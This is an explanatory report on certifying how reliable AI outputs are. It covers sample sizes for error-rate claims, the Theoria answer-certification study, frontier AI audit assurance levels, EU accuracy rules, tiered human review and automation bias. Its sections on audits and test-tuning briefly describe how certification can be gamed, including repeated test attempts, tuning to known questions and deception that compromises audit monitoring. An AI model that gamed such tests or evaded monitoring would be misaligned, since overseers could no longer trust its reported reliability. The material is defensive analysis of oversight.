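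Each tier needs its own error rate, and even that is an average. If half of the top tier has an error rate of 0.2% and the other half 3%, the tier averages 1.6% and meets the limit of 1.67%. A company that set its line at 98.3% would still want to check the half with the 3% error rate.

### How many outputs to check

If a tier's true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit $p_0$, the evaluator needs a sample so large that a tier at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

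$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}.$$

The 98.3% line corresponds to an error rate of one in 60 (1.67%), which gives $n = 179$. The table compares this with other limits.

| Limit on the error rate | Where the limit comes from | Outputs needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | a middle tier that starts at 90%, or SIL 1 | 29 |
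| 1.67% | the company's top tier | 179 |
| 1% | SIL 2 | 299 |
| 0.17% | the top tier if an error costs ten times as much | 1,796 |
| 0.1% | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | SIL 4 | 29,956 |

At the strictest limits, testing finished outputs becomes very expensive, which is one reason IEC 61508 also sets rules for how engineers design and build a device.

A sample of 179 outputs is enough to protect the buyer, but a developer with a good tier would often fail. A tier with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below the limit, would produce at least one error in 179 outputs 59% of the time. A larger sample that allows some errors makes it easier for a good tier to pass.

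| Errors allowed | Outputs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 179 | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | 283 | 59% | 22% |
| 2 | 376 | 71% | 27% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before the test starts. If they plan to check 179 outputs, find an error and then extend the sample to 283, the tier has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

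The outputs also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 18 questions give 180 outputs, but a model that misunderstands a question will probably get most of the ten versions wrong. If all ten were always right or wrong together, 180 correct outputs would show only that the error rate is below about 15%.

Someone then has to mark the sample, and a model used as the judge can make mistakes. In the experiment on solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 2.3% of correct answers even when it saw the reference. At that rate, it would report at least one error in 179 correct answers about 98% of the time, so a person would have to check every error it reported. Errors that the judge misses are harder to correct because nobody rechecks the answers it accepts. If it misses 11.1% of wrong answers, as Claude did without the reference, an upper limit of 1.67% on the error rate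 it finds corresponds to a limit of about 1.9% on the actual error rate. If it misses 46.6%, as Claude did with one system's answers, the limit on the actual rate is 3.1%.

### Theoria's certified answers

Some systems certify answers one at a time by checking the reasoning behind each. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes one that either certifies an answer or declines to give it. One model solves the problem using web search, and another rewrites the solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem.

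LLM judges then check the starting state and each step separately. If the argument relies on an unstated assumption, the assumption either appears as an unjustified change or is missing from the state, and a careful judge can notice either problem. A filter dismisses pedantic objections, and the system makes a limited number of attempts to repair a failed proof. The method can't catch every error. If the starting state has "at least" where the problem has "at most" and the judge misses it, the answer can still be wrong even if every later step is valid.

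The main test used HLE-Verified Gold, a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Requested | 200 |
| Stopped by content filters | 6 |
| Crashed | 9 |
| Completed | 185 |
| Declined | 80 |
| Certified | 105 |
| Certified, and matching the answer key | 96 |
| Certified, and correct or defensible according to model graders | 105 |

Under strict marking, 96 of 105 certified answers were correct, or 91.4%, with a 95% interval from 84.5% to 95.4%. The solving model alone was right on 83.8% of the 185 problems, so the error rate among certified answers was roughly half the model's overall rate. But the system also declined 58 problems that the solving model had got right.

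A much simpler method did as well. Saldivar and Slivinski had two models give each answer a confidence score and took the 105 answers each model scored highest. One model's selection contained 97 correct answers and the other's 98. The step-by-step judges did better on 95 proofs with deliberately planted errors. They caught 94.7% of these, while a judge that read the whole proof at once caught 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. A certified answer also comes with a record that lets a reader find and dispute a particular step, which a confidence score does not allow.

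The favourable figure, 105 out of 105, looks like proof of perfect reliability, but the sample is too small for that. For a perfect score on $n$ outputs, the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{105}{108.84} \approx 96.5\%.$$

The true error rate could therefore be as high as 3.5%, about twice the invoice tier's limit. This interval allows for a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided method behind the figure of 179 gives a lower bound of 97.2% accuracy, still below the 98.3% the tier requires. On 65 graduate-level science questions from another test, GPQA Diamond, 33 of 34 certified answers were right (97.1%, with an interval from 85.1% to 99.5%).

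The 105 certified answers were also probably not all correct. Nine disagreed with the answer key, and the favourable figure counts all nine as defensible. Saldivar and Slivinski also put these nine to a panel of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel consistently favoured Theoria's answer on two and the key's on one, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six. Precision is 93.3% if those six count as errors and 99.0%, with a lower bound of 94.8%, if they count as correct.

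The rule for favourable marking can only raise the score, because it allows an answer that disagrees with the key to become correct but never marks down an answer that matches a mistaken key. A fairer procedure would give the adjudicators a mixture of matching and non-matching answers without telling them which ones matched. Hiding the labels may matter, because on one problem three of the four models chose Theoria's answer when the labels were hidden, but only one did when the official answer was labelled.

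The adjudicators were all language models, some from the same families as the models used inside Theoria, so they may miss the same errors. Human experts in each subject would be more expensive, but they would only need to review the nine disputed answers and a sample of the rest, so the cost would be modest. If a developer wants to sell the certificate, someone else should choose the adjudicators.

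### Levels that rank audits

An outside auditor can check a developer's figures, but how much that adds depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Like the levels in Common Criteria, they rank confidence in an audit's conclusions, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

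| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | test one system for a few weeks, with some internal information | gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | spend months on systems and company practices, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests | undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
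| AAL-3, high | monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | deception that compromises the monitoring itself | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | verify hardware and logs continuously and make unannounced inspections | entirely new methods of evasion | several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some early pilots had already reached AAL-1.

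The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not feasible when the proposal was written in January 2026. To rule out secret training runs, auditors would need a reliable account of how a company uses all of its computing power, and the methods for this are immature. AAL-4 would also need tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure and ways to confirm that nobody has altered the chips. Companies are reluctant to expose their model weights, and tools that let outsiders run tests without seeing the weights had been tried only on small systems that were not in commercial use. There are institutional obstacles too, since AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors who are not paid by the company they audit. The proposal estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

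An AAL could appear on a certificate for a tier of outputs, but it could not replace the error rate. The invoice certificate might read "below 1.67%, AAL-1". A buyer would then know that the auditor had relied heavily on what the company said, for instance about which model its customers use. At AAL-2, the auditors would check for themselves that the model they tested is the one in use. This is a large improvement for a claim about error rates, because even a good test of the wrong model doesn't measure the error rate of the model customers use.

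Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a scheme that mostly ranks the AI system instead. Their prototype, in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), gives a whole system one of four ratings:

1. The assessors did not have adequate access.
2. They had access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice.
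4. The system meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

The first rating describes the assessment and the other three describe the system, so the four ratings don't form a single scale. A system with the first rating might be better than one with the second, just as an F in the Admiralty code does not mean a worse source than an E. The prototype also treats access as either adequate or not, whereas the AALs distinguish four degrees of scrutiny. A certificate could give the rating and the AAL separately.

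To reach a rating, assessors interview people ranging from the system's managers to its users, collect documents, and grade each stage of development as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. They grade the process and its results separately. For example, one grade covers how carefully the team studied an organisation's existing work practices, and another covers how well the system fits them.

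These grades depend on what the rest of the industry does. If every invoice reader on the market gets 10% of amounts wrong, one with the same error rate could be industry-leading and still be unfit for use without review. A rating of 4 therefore can't replace a measured error rate.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool that labels business documents, which its owner had already withdrawn, and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The prototype uncovered real problems. For example, the document tool was developed because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. But the team didn't collect data on outcomes, such as the models' measured performance, in either pilot, so the half of the scheme that grades results is largely untested. Six experts the team interviewed mostly found the scheme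 comprehensive and usable, though one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

### What Article 15 asks developers to declare

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article does not set a minimum level or specify a metric. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

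The law therefore leaves a lot to technical standards. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places certification last, after laws, standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools. Without a standard, two honest developers could both declare "95% accuracy" and mean different things.

Developers who follow a harmonised standard get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this takes effect only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission announced the first such reference under the Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, so it deals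 more with how a developer organises its work than with how often the system is right.

The general standard for accuracy is at a much earlier stage. In May 2025, Part 2 of a planned "trustworthiness framework" covered both accuracy and robustness, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency, and Portail Qualité listed no part on accuracy. DIN began a project for a separate Part 4 on accuracy on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, but does not specify whether it will prescribe particular metrics.

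The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A project that started in August 2026 is unlikely to meet that date. Outsiders may also find it hard to follow the drafting. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman called for more openness in how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

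Article 15 does not appear to rule out graded metrics. It refers to "levels" and "metrics" in the plural, and appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define its terms. A developer could probably declare an error rate and coverage for each tier. Suppose that 60% of a system's outputs are in a top tier with a 1% error rate, 30% in a middle tier with a 6% error rate, and 10% in a bottom tier with a 26% error rate. The overall accuracy is 95%. A developer could declare only that figure, but a user who saw all three tiers would know which outputs to check.

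Metrics that measure something other than correctness have a weaker claim to count as accuracy metrics under Article 15. An average rubric score may mix accuracy with tone and completeness, and a reliance certificate records how stable a recommendation is, not whether it is right. Article 15 also mentions other relevant performance metrics, so a developer could declare these measures alongside an error rate. Declaring them instead of an error rate would be risky, at least until a standard or a court settles what "accuracy" covers.

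A declaration can also be complete but give little reassurance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no checks for compliance, including whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. A system with a documented accuracy of 60% would pass this check. Whether 60% is "appropriate" depends on the stakes, so it can't be determined by testing the outputs.

### Updates and tuning to the test

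Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but developers may update a model every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate. There is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material.

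The cautious approach is to treat any change to the model, prompt or settings as material, since small changes can move outputs between tiers. For the invoice system, a monthly update would mean marking at least 2,148 top-tier outputs a year. Testing only after major updates would require less marking, but the developer would have to decide which updates are major and would have a reason to call most of them minor. An automatic trigger for retesting is harder to abuse. For example, a sudden rise in the share of outputs in the top tier from 40% to 55% could trigger a test, because either the system has improved or its probabilities have become too high. Marking a new sample can show which.

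A certificate also gives developers a reason to tune their models to the certified test. If they know the questions, they can train a model on the answers without making it better at the task. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments where the company cannot see or influence the tests. Saldivar and Slivinski took a simpler precaution with Theoria. They reserved the first 100 problems for development and drew the test sample from the rest.

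Secret questions don't prevent a developer from trying again. A tier with an error rate of exactly 1.67% has about a 5% chance of producing 179 outputs without an error, but if the developer can submit ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The auditor could require 316 outputs without an error from each of the ten attempts, which would keep the total chance of a false pass below 5%. This works only if the auditor knows about every attempt, including any that the developer made privately with similar questions.

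Where privacy rules allow, it is better for the auditor to draw the sample from real use after the system is released. The developer then can't know in advance which invoices the auditor will pick, and the sample comes from the population that the certificate describes.

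## Attaching rules to tiers

A company can attach rules to tiers of outputs, for example by releasing its AI system's most reliable outputs automatically and having people check the rest. Regulators usually attach rules to tiers of uses, demanding more evidence for some uses of AI than for others. There are good arguments for sorting outputs, but the published tests are small, and reviewers often follow a label instead of checking the output itself.

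### An argument in four premises

The case for treating one system's outputs differently depends on four premises:

1. The outputs differ in reliability, and someone can tell which ones are more reliable before anyone uses them.
2. The sorting stays accurate while the system is in use.
3. The rule for each tier is proportionate to the harm that an error could do.
4. People who benefit from a high tier cannot cheaply manipulate it.

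Suppose a system reads 1,000 invoices, an undetected error costs 100, and fully reviewing an invoice costs 5. The top tier contains 400 invoices with a 1% error rate, and the other 600 have a 10% error rate. Reviewing everything costs 5,000, and reviewing nothing costs 6,400 in expected errors. A rule of reviewing only the lower tier costs 3,400. But if invoices from new suppliers raise the top tier's error rate to 6%, that rule costs 5,400, more than reviewing everything.

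Earlier experiments support the first premise fairly well, since even overconfident models often give higher probabilities to their correct answers. The main objection is that some errors look reliable. When Tan and colleagues studied errors that a model repeated in every sample, a detector based on variation between samples did no better than chance. Sorting can still be worthwhile, because the top tier needs only a low error rate, and an evaluator can estimate that rate by checking some of the tier's answers, without knowing in advance which are wrong.

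### Release, spot check, gate or hold

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system that sorts decisions into four tiers. "Auto" decisions take effect without review. "Spot check" decisions also take effect, but people review a 10% sample. "Gate" decisions wait for a reviewer's approval. "Hold", the strictest tier, also suspends the case.

A language model works through each case in separate steps, such as retrieving documents, checking rules and challenging the draft decision. A final step sets the tier based on the record, and can raise it above the default but never lower it. The software calculates some of the warning signs, such as the share of sources that returned data, so the model's stated confidence can't improve them.

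Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. For each one, the system had to uphold the refusal, overturn all or part of it, or send it back because the insurer had made a procedural mistake.

| Tier | Decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | 0 | 0 |
| Spot check | 4 | 0 |
| Gate | 6 | 2 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 |

The system therefore got nine cases right, although Seck's text says ten. Two simpler systems, each consisting of prompts to a language model, got five and four right (the text says six and five).

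The system sent both wrong decisions to a reviewer, as designed. But it stopped seven of the 11 cases, so two errors placed at random would both have been among those seven 38% of the time. Four correct spot-check decisions are also compatible with an error rate of up to 53%. The simpler systems had no way to send cases for review, so none of their errors could be flagged. Seck chose the cases to expose failures that the design addresses, and accepts that 11 are too few to estimate accuracy reliably.

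One of the errors shows how a gate can help even when a system's self-checking goes wrong. A patient wanted surgery at two levels of the neck, but only one level met the criteria. The system first correctly decided to overturn part of the refusal. That decision failed the system's challenge step, and the system switched to overturning the whole refusal. The new decision also failed, and the two failures sent the case to a reviewer.

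In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) proposes that an LLM judge rate every output as high, medium or low on three scales: the harm a wrong conclusion could do, policy alignment (whether the conclusion follows the organisation's rules), and evidential alignment (whether evidence supports the stated reasons). A medium or low rating on either alignment scale flags the output for an expert.

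The expert can use separate ratings to decide what to look for. In a hypothetical example, a model recommends rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The recommendation follows the lender's policy, but research has found that employment history only weakly predicts default after controlling for income stability. The expert therefore knows to question the model's reason.

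In a small trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 57 treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written one plan per patient. When Gemini rated the same plans again with the same settings, 84% kept their policy rating and 81% kept their evidence rating.

The flags would also have been too common to save reviewers much time. Only 42% of the specialists' plans got a high evidence rating, so at least 58% of them would have needed review, along with at least 63% of GPT-4's. The judge compared each plan with a single guideline, so it marked down sound reasoning based on other evidence. Tempest-Walters presents the trial as a test of repeatability and leaves the link between ratings and patients' outcomes to later work.

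### Keeping the sorting accurate

The second premise is easier to doubt. When Terven and colleagues applied a threshold chosen for one set of questions to another set, the error rate among released answers rose from 23% to 63%. A company may not notice that its customers have started asking different questions.

If reviewers saw only the lower tiers, they would miss errors in the top tier, however common those became. Random checks of the top tier are the best answer to this objection, and they are a reason to prefer Seck's "spot check" to "auto".

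Checking a 10% sample helps measure the error rate but prevents few errors, since it misses nine in ten. It also works better for large organisations. A company that makes 2,000 top-tier decisions a month would check 200 of them, more than the 179 error-free outputs needed to show that the error rate is below 1.67%. A company that makes 100 a month would check only 10, so reaching 179 would take a year and a half, and it might have replaced the model by then. A small organisation would therefore have to check a much larger share.

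### Rules that attach to uses

Tempest-Walters rates harm but doesn't use the rating to route outputs, so a medium evidence rating flags trivial and dangerous outputs alike. This falls short of the third premise. Regulators, by contrast, tend to consider harm first.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a seven-step framework for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it and assesses the model risk. It then plans how to show that the model's output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The FDA still listed the guidance as a non-binding draft in March 2026.

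Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The guidance gives two hypothetical examples:

| | Choosing which trial participants can go home after a dose | Checking how full vials of a drug are |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | high, because the model alone decides | low, because staff also measure a sample from each batch |
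| Decision consequence | high, because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction at home | high, because a wrong volume could cause medication errors |
| Model risk | high | medium |

Higher model risk calls for stricter performance criteria and more documentation. The risk rating does not depend on the model's accuracy, so even a very accurate model has high model risk if it alone decides who goes home.

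The first example also has tiers of outputs, since the model sorts participants into low-risk and high-risk groups and only the high-risk group stays in hospital. The two kinds of tier can therefore work together. The use determines how much evidence the company needs before relying on the "low risk" label. The second example has a possible weakness, because an extra check reduces the model's influence only if the check is independent of the model. Measuring a vial meets that condition, but a doctor who has already seen the model's prediction may just agree with it.

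The FDA is considering a similar structure for medical devices that use generative AI. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA would assess how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, supports this two-part structure but wants the FDA to refine it. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that high-level departures had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

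The EU's AI Act also sorts uses of AI. Besides defining a high-risk class, it bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets transparency duties for systems such as chatbots. Most other uses have few duties or none. The high-risk duties, like the accuracy requirement, start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

Legal risk tiers depend on a system's use rather than its accuracy, so a recruitment system that is right 99.9% of the time is still high-risk and a recipe chatbot that is wrong a third of the time is not. Classifying by use is a sensible first step because a regulator can usually establish a system's purpose before it produces any outputs. But it puts the system's easy and doubtful outputs in the same legal class. Developers could use output tiers within a high-risk system to decide where human oversight is most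 useful, as long as the system as a whole still met its legal duties.

### Who gains from a high tier

People manipulate scores when a cutoff matters enough. Teachers in New York used to grade their own schools' final exams. In 2019, Thomas Dee and colleagues estimated that they had inflated about 40% of scores near the pass marks, probably to help their students. The practice ended after the state changed how schools graded the exams.

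Credit ratings are a closer parallel, because financial regulators used them in rules about which investments were safe enough for banks and pension funds. Companies that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Conflicts of interest were part of the reason, but the agencies had also badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices.

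An AI vendor that charges for each automated decision earns more when more cases fall in the top tier. People affected by a decision may also try to influence it. In Seck's test, one appeal used coercive language to demand approval, and the system upheld the refusal and put the case on hold. That is encouraging, but people can evade a filter for known patterns more easily once they learn which patterns it detects.

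It matters who assigns the tiers. Toh and Jain (2026) discuss this for tiers of access to AI models in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Developers can assign tiers quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have more authority but act slowly and draw coarse lines. Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent body assign the tiers. They also give each model the highest tier indicated by any criterion, so a developer can't escape strict rules for a powerful model by saying it is for education.

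An independent body could approve the sorting method and then check random samples, with penalties if the error rate is too high. It could not assign a tier to each of millions of outputs itself. Manipulation would still be possible, but less likely to be worthwhile.

### How people treat labelled outputs

An accurate tier can still make decisions worse if people stop thinking when they see it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that fluent answers let users feel they know something without having evaluated it. Their argument is conceptual, but experiments have found similar behaviour with labels.

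In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
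|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If reviewers at an approval gate behaved the same way, even the experts would approve more than half of the errors. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the system's would help, though it takes more time.

Errors are especially hard to catch in reliable tiers. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for an object. The searchers missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. A reviewer of top-tier outputs, where errors are rare, may therefore miss a larger share of them. Airports deal with this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage, and a company could plant known errors among the outputs its reviewers check.

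People also learn to ignore warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were trivial, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit can extend to the important ones. Labelling only the doubtful outputs may also make people trust unlabelled errors more. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

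Review can also become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 software-flagged claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Such a process would count as human review under a rule that requires only a doctor's signature. A better rule would also require the organisation to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

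Labels can sometimes help. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants less likely to agree with a model's medical answers and more accurate overall. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not improve the decisions the two made together. An organisation should therefore test its labels on its own staff. The share of outputs that experts override is a poor measure of success because, as Tempest-Walters points out, seeing a low score may make experts more likely to override an output.

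### Jumps in obligation

A sharp cutoff between tiers does little harm to a company that set it based on its own costs, but a cutoff that triggers legal duties can do more harm because it often adds a large fixed cost at an arbitrary point.

In France, many labour rules begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. Luis Garicano and colleagues showed in 2016 that unusually many firms stay just below that size. Similarly, if an error rate below 1% exempted AI developers from an expensive audit, a developer at 1.1% would have a strong reason to look for an easier test. The rule would also give developers already below 1% no reason to improve further.

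Duties that rise gradually avoid the jump. For example, a company could review a randomly chosen share of outputs equal to ten times their probability of being wrong:

| Probability of being correct | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10% |
| 98% | 20% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 90% or less | 100% |

A sliding scale is somewhat less efficient than a well-placed cutoff, because the company reviews some safe outputs and releases some doubtful ones. The advantages are that moving an output from 89.9% to 90.1% gains almost nothing, and the company collects data on errors at every level. The scale is easy to program but harder to write into a law that ordinary businesses have to follow.

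### Liability for errors in the top tier

If a company automatically releases 10,000 outputs with a 1% error rate, it should expect about 100 errors. That may be a sensible decision, but the low average doesn't help a customer who receives one of the errors. In a negligence case, the company's records could help either side, as evidence that it had measured the risk carefully or that it knew errors would occur and skipped a cheap check.

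A label is unlikely to move responsibility away from the company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was negligent. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as an invoice paid twice.

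The company and the developer can use a contract to divide the cost of errors. A developer that certifies an error rate below 1.67% does not break its promise when one output is wrong. It would be reasonable for the company to pay for or insure against the errors it agreed to accept, and for the developer to pay if an independent sample shows that the rate is above the limit.

When an error passes an approval gate, the reviewer is easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control. An employer that gives reviewers a few seconds per case should be responsible for what they miss.

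### The White House accord and the case for pass or fail

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

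The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the following, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
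| January 2027 | adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| January 2027 | try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

None of these commitments requires graded results. The minimum standards could require stricter controls for less reliable outputs, and an auditor could report an assurance level with its findings. But a company could keep its commitments with a list of controls marked "in place" or "not in place".

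There is a good case for such plain rules. Anyone can find out whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December. Someone checking whether the error rate of its top tier is below 1.67% has to define an error, draw a fair sample and mark it, and the company can dispute each step. Drink-driving laws use a fixed alcohol limit for similar reasons. Crash risk rises gradually with alcohol, but drivers can know the limit in advance and the police can enforce it with a breath test.

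The drawback of a pass-or-fail rule is that a company can do the least that meets it. A superficial audit satisfies a duty to hire an auditor just as a thorough one does, and a company that has passed has no further reason to improve. Regulators could set a pass-or-fail minimum and also require companies to publish the error rate and coverage of each tier. A breach of the minimum would be fairly easy to prove, and customers could compare the companies that passed.
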